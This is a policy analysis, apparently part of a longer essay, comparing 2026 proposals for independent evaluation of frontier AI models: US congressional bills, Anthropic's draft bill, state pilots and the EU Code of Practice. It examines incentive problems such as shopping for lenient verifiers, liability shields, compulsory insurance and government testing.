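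By December 4, Congress had three bills to consider, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and in what the developer needs to show:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.
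- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, but a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, against standards that the government had set.

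The choice of IVO matters more under the revised FRONTIER Act because the Act sets no binding standards. If the law doesn't define how safe a model must be, two honest IVOs can apply different standards to the same model, and a developer that is free to choose will prefer the one with the lower standard. Binding standards would narrow these differences but not remove them, because IVOs would still have to judge how hard to test.

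Under MONITOR, a developer could not sell its model without a pass. That would make a pass much more valuable, so MONITOR would need stronger protection against lenient verifiers than a law that only required a report. Schiff had earlier favored "truly independent monitors" inside the companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

SAFE would stop developers from shopping among private assessors for the tests that government staff carry out. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, developers would remain under the arrangements already in place, apart from emergency orders to halt a model.

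### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has proposed two different arrangements for AI evaluators. In June 2026, it published a policy framework that called for qualified independent evaluators. According to Fathom, the framework supported licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but not to hold a license. Developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

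Under the payment rule, an evaluator would still have a reason to please a developer that might hire it again. Pooled funding would remove this pressure if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

The bill would require an evaluator to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls a catastrophe. Whether a risk is imminent is a matter of judgment, so a lenient evaluator could easily protect its client from a block by describing a danger as serious but not yet imminent.

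Anthropic told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in its June framework. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It singled out a part about state laws, not evaluators.

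### States and the European Union

Connecticut has gone further than any other state. A law enacted in spring 2026 created a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Participation is voluntary. AI Frontiers reports that certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

Even with only five verifiers to choose from, shopping for a favorable result is a problem if a company can privately try them all and publish only the best result. Connecticut could prevent much of this by requiring companies to register each request before an independent verification organization (IVO) starts work.

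California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, offered a stronger reward. It would have protected developers from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of the IVO model.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk. There is no licensing system for these evaluators. The developer chooses them and explains its choice in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

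The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's requirements. A developer can also proceed without one if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions are reasonable, because repeating every test for a minor update would waste scarce experts' time. But they also give developers reasons to describe a new model as a small change from an old one and to offer terms that good evaluators will refuse.

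The AI Office can check such claims because the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The possibility of a second evaluation discourages catering more than the choice of the first evaluator, provided the Commission uses this power often enough for developers to expect it.

| Arrangement | Assessor | Who licenses or oversees the assessor | Who sees the findings | What a pass brings |
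|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditor whom the developer picks and pays | Nobody | The developer's board committee | No legal benefit |
| Great American AI Act draft | IVO | CAISI | Federal and state attorneys general, if there is a violation or threat | Less risk of court action |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | IVO that the developer usually picks and pays | Federal government | Federal overseers | Compliance with the audit duty |
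| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVO | Commerce Department regulator | The regulator | Less risk of a government block |
| MONITOR Act | IVO | Commerce Department regulator | The regulator | Approval to release the model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Commerce Department | The department | Less risk of a government block |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluator whom the developer may pay | Registration, but no license | Commerce Department, if there is an imminent risk | Little ground for a block |
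| Connecticut pilot | IVO that the developer usually picks and pays | State consumer-protection department | The public, through the certificate | Help in court |
| SB 813 (failed) | Private body that the developer usually picks and pays | State attorney general | The public, through the certificate | Protection from tort claims |
| EU Code of Practice | Outsiders whom the developer picks | No license, but required qualifications | EU AI Office | Help in showing compliance |

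### The case for competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, uses the term "regulatory markets" for a system in which the government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government takes away the license of any that miss the target.

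Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, favors a voluntary version that he compares to bank supervision. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The government would periodically audit the private bodies and could revoke the license of any that ignored violations.

Both proposals respond to a weakness in government regulation. AI developers understand their models better than any agency does, and they release new ones faster than legislators can amend a law. A verifier can pay higher salaries than a government department and replace an outdated test within weeks. With several verifiers, a mistake by one doesn't affect the whole industry, and a new firm with a better method can win business without needing an official body to adopt it. Fathom adds that this arrangement separates three jobs, with one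 party building the system, another testing it and the government setting the standard.

Verifiers can compete on quality only if someone can tell which ones are good. Accident records make this possible for self-driving cars, but AI catastrophes are too rare to serve the same purpose. Suppose each developer has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year under good oversight and a 1% chance under lax oversight. A lax verifier with five clients would still have about a 60% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and its record would then look as good as a strict rival's.

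The government could instead judge verifiers by their methods, but the field has few settled methods to use as a benchmark. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the evaluator Rumman Chowdhury says that in every project she helps the client define good performance. That may be the only sensible way to test a new product, but it gives the client a say in the standard. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, would make accreditation the first priority and says clients can't tell which evaluators are competent.

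These interviews mostly concern ordinary business uses of AI, where a customer may eventually notice that an evaluator missed a fault. Fathom, which supports IVOs, distinguishes these uses from catastrophic risks. It thinks verification of catastrophic risks should be compulsory, and that a competitive market more naturally suits voluntary verification. This is a considerable concession, since the federal bills mainly concern catastrophic risks.

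### Hiring the referee

AI Frontiers objects that a verifier whose client can replace it has a financial reason to lower its standards. The history of credit ratings supports this objection, and competition among issuer-paid agencies mostly made the problem worse. Supporters of IVOs can reply that rating agencies faced little official supervision before the financial crisis, while the government would license an IVO and could close it down. The threat of losing its license raises R in the condition for catering, where R is what an IVO loses if it is exposed.

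The threat of closing a verifier is weaker if there are few of them, because closing one would leave its clients without an assessor and increase the power of the rest. Auditing has already had this problem. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 left only four large firms. In 2005, KPMG, one of the four, admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed to a $456 million settlement instead of taking the firm to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the four to three. With at most five IVOs in Connecticut, state officials could face the same choice.

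Fines, suspensions and bans on new clients would give a regulator milder penalties that it could use more readily. As in the Gujarat experiment, the regulator could also assign IVOs to developers at random, pay them from a common fund and order a second IVO to repeat a random sample of evaluations. Developers would still pay for oversight, and private experts would still provide it, but a lenient IVO would win no extra work. The main drawback would be that IVOs no longer compete for clients, since Hadfield and Ball value that competition.

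### When a pass is also a legal shield

Capital rules gave banks a reason to want AAA ratings whether or not the ratings were accurate. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013), by Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris, models how this can change an agency's behavior. In the model, an agency normally has to investigate securities because investors pay only for informative ratings. But if the regulatory benefit of a high rating is large enough, issuers will pay for that benefit alone, and the agency does best to stop investigating and give everyone high ratings.

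A liability shield works in the same way. Suppose an AI developer expects lawsuits to cost it an average of $100 million a year, and a certificate without legal effect would bring it $3 million in extra sales. The developer would pay up to $3 million for a lenient certificate. If the certificate also blocked all the lawsuits, the developer would pay up to $103 million, even though the verifier had learned nothing more about the model.

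If the chance of exposure is 10%, a verifier that cares only about money would refuse a $3 million offer if exposure would cost it more than $30 million, but it would refuse $103 million only if exposure would cost it more than about $1 billion. Few AI evaluators are worth nearly that much. Developers would rarely offer such sums openly, but they could offer long contracts and related consulting work.

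The shield can also make outsiders less likely to learn how an assessor reached its conclusion. One of the main ways they find out is through internal documents that companies have to hand over in lawsuits. Much of the evidence about the CPDO, for instance, came from a court case. If a certificate stops cases before documents are handed over, it protects the verifier as well as the developer.

A good argument for some legal reward is that, without one, a careful developer may see little reason to join a voluntary scheme, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products. Connecticut's version is safer than SB 813's because a company with a certificate still has to defend itself, so a court can examine how it earned the certificate. A law could also withhold the benefit from any company that concealed an earlier failed evaluation, which would discourage developers from shopping for a lenient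 evaluator.

### Compulsory insurance

The alternative in AI Frontiers' essay is to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay the claims, whereas a lenient verifier risks only its reputation and license. A developer could still choose the cheapest of several quotes, which would often come from the insurer with the most optimistic estimate. But insurers know this and have a reason to raise their prices to compensate.

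Insurance could also change who hires evaluators. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organization, began in the 1890s with money from fire insurers that wanted to know which electrical equipment was dangerous. Insurers of AI companies could similarly pay for tests and charge higher premiums for models with bad results. If an evaluator missed dangers, the insurer that hired it would lose money.

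This works only if insurers can price the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The expected annual loss is $10 million if the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, and $1 billion if it is 1 in 100. Insurers can't tell from experience which estimate is right. Even if six developers went ten years without a catastrophe, that record would be consistent with any annual chance per developer up to about 5%.

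Insurers have often responded to such uncertainty by refusing cover. Many stopped insuring against terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the market recovered only after Congress agreed in 2002 to share the largest losses. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions.

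Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to carry private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. Beyond that, all operators share the cost of an accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argues that nuclear insurers have acted partly as regulators by inspecting plants and refusing bad risks. He proposes limited liability with compulsory insurance for AI developers. The reactor scheme covers a small part of the worst possible loss, but insurers still stand to lose money in an accident, and operators have a reason to watch one another.

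But an insurer that would pay at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. It will work to prevent moderate accidents, which are more common, but has no financial reason to spend extra on preventing the very worst. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff also warn that cybersecurity insurers have done less to improve their customers' defenses than many people had hoped.

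Compulsory insurance looks most useful for harms that are frequent enough for insurers to learn from, such as fraud or damage by AI agents. Its usefulness also depends on developers being liable. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give them a risk to insure against. A liability shield like SB 813's would have removed much of the reason to buy a policy.

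### Grading the audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside experts use confidential information to check frontier AI companies' safety claims. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can see how much access the auditors had and how much confidence to place in an audit. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. Higher levels require broader access and more evidence. At the highest, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The researchers recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as an early goal for the most advanced ones.

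With such labels, a company could not present a ten-day review as equivalent to months of work inside its offices. Lawmakers could also tie legal benefits to a particular level. For example, SB 813's shield would have been less worrying if it had required a very thorough audit.

The levels describe how well an auditor could detect a problem, but not whether the auditor wants to report it. A third-level audit by a firm that fears losing its client may be less reliable than a second-level audit by a firm that doesn't. The levels also don't stop developers from shopping among firms that audit at the same level, so they would work best alongside a public register of every audit a developer had commissioned.

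### When public bodies should test

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing systems in other high-risk industries to decide which work governments should do themselves. They recommend direct involvement by public bodies when the risk is severe, the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to verify. In AI, this covers safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internal workings or other confidential details. They would leave tests that only send prompts to a model, and reviews of a company's security and management, to private auditors under public supervision.

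By this reasoning, government staff should test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and a private firm could check whether the developer has followed its own procedures. The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to this for dangerous capabilities. The British government already does this kind of testing through UK AISI, although it often depends on developers' cooperation. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, a number comparable to the whole specialist workforce that Brundage and colleagues counted at the start of 2026.

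A government evaluator doesn't depend on developers for contracts, but it may need to please politicians. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the American testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been told to report informally to a White House office. An administration could press the center to clear a model because it wants American companies to lead, or to find fault with a model because it is in a dispute with the developer. Developers can also lobby their government, though they can't choose among governments as easily as among private evaluators.

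Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also come to see things its way. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its bank supervision from the Columbia professor David Beim, who reported in 2009 that supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. American nuclear regulators limit how long an on-site inspector can stay at one plant. The SAFE AI Act could similarly limit how long an evaluator stays at one company. It could also require evaluators to publish their findings before the Commerce Secretary decides whether to block a model, so that the secretary could still overrule them, but only in public.
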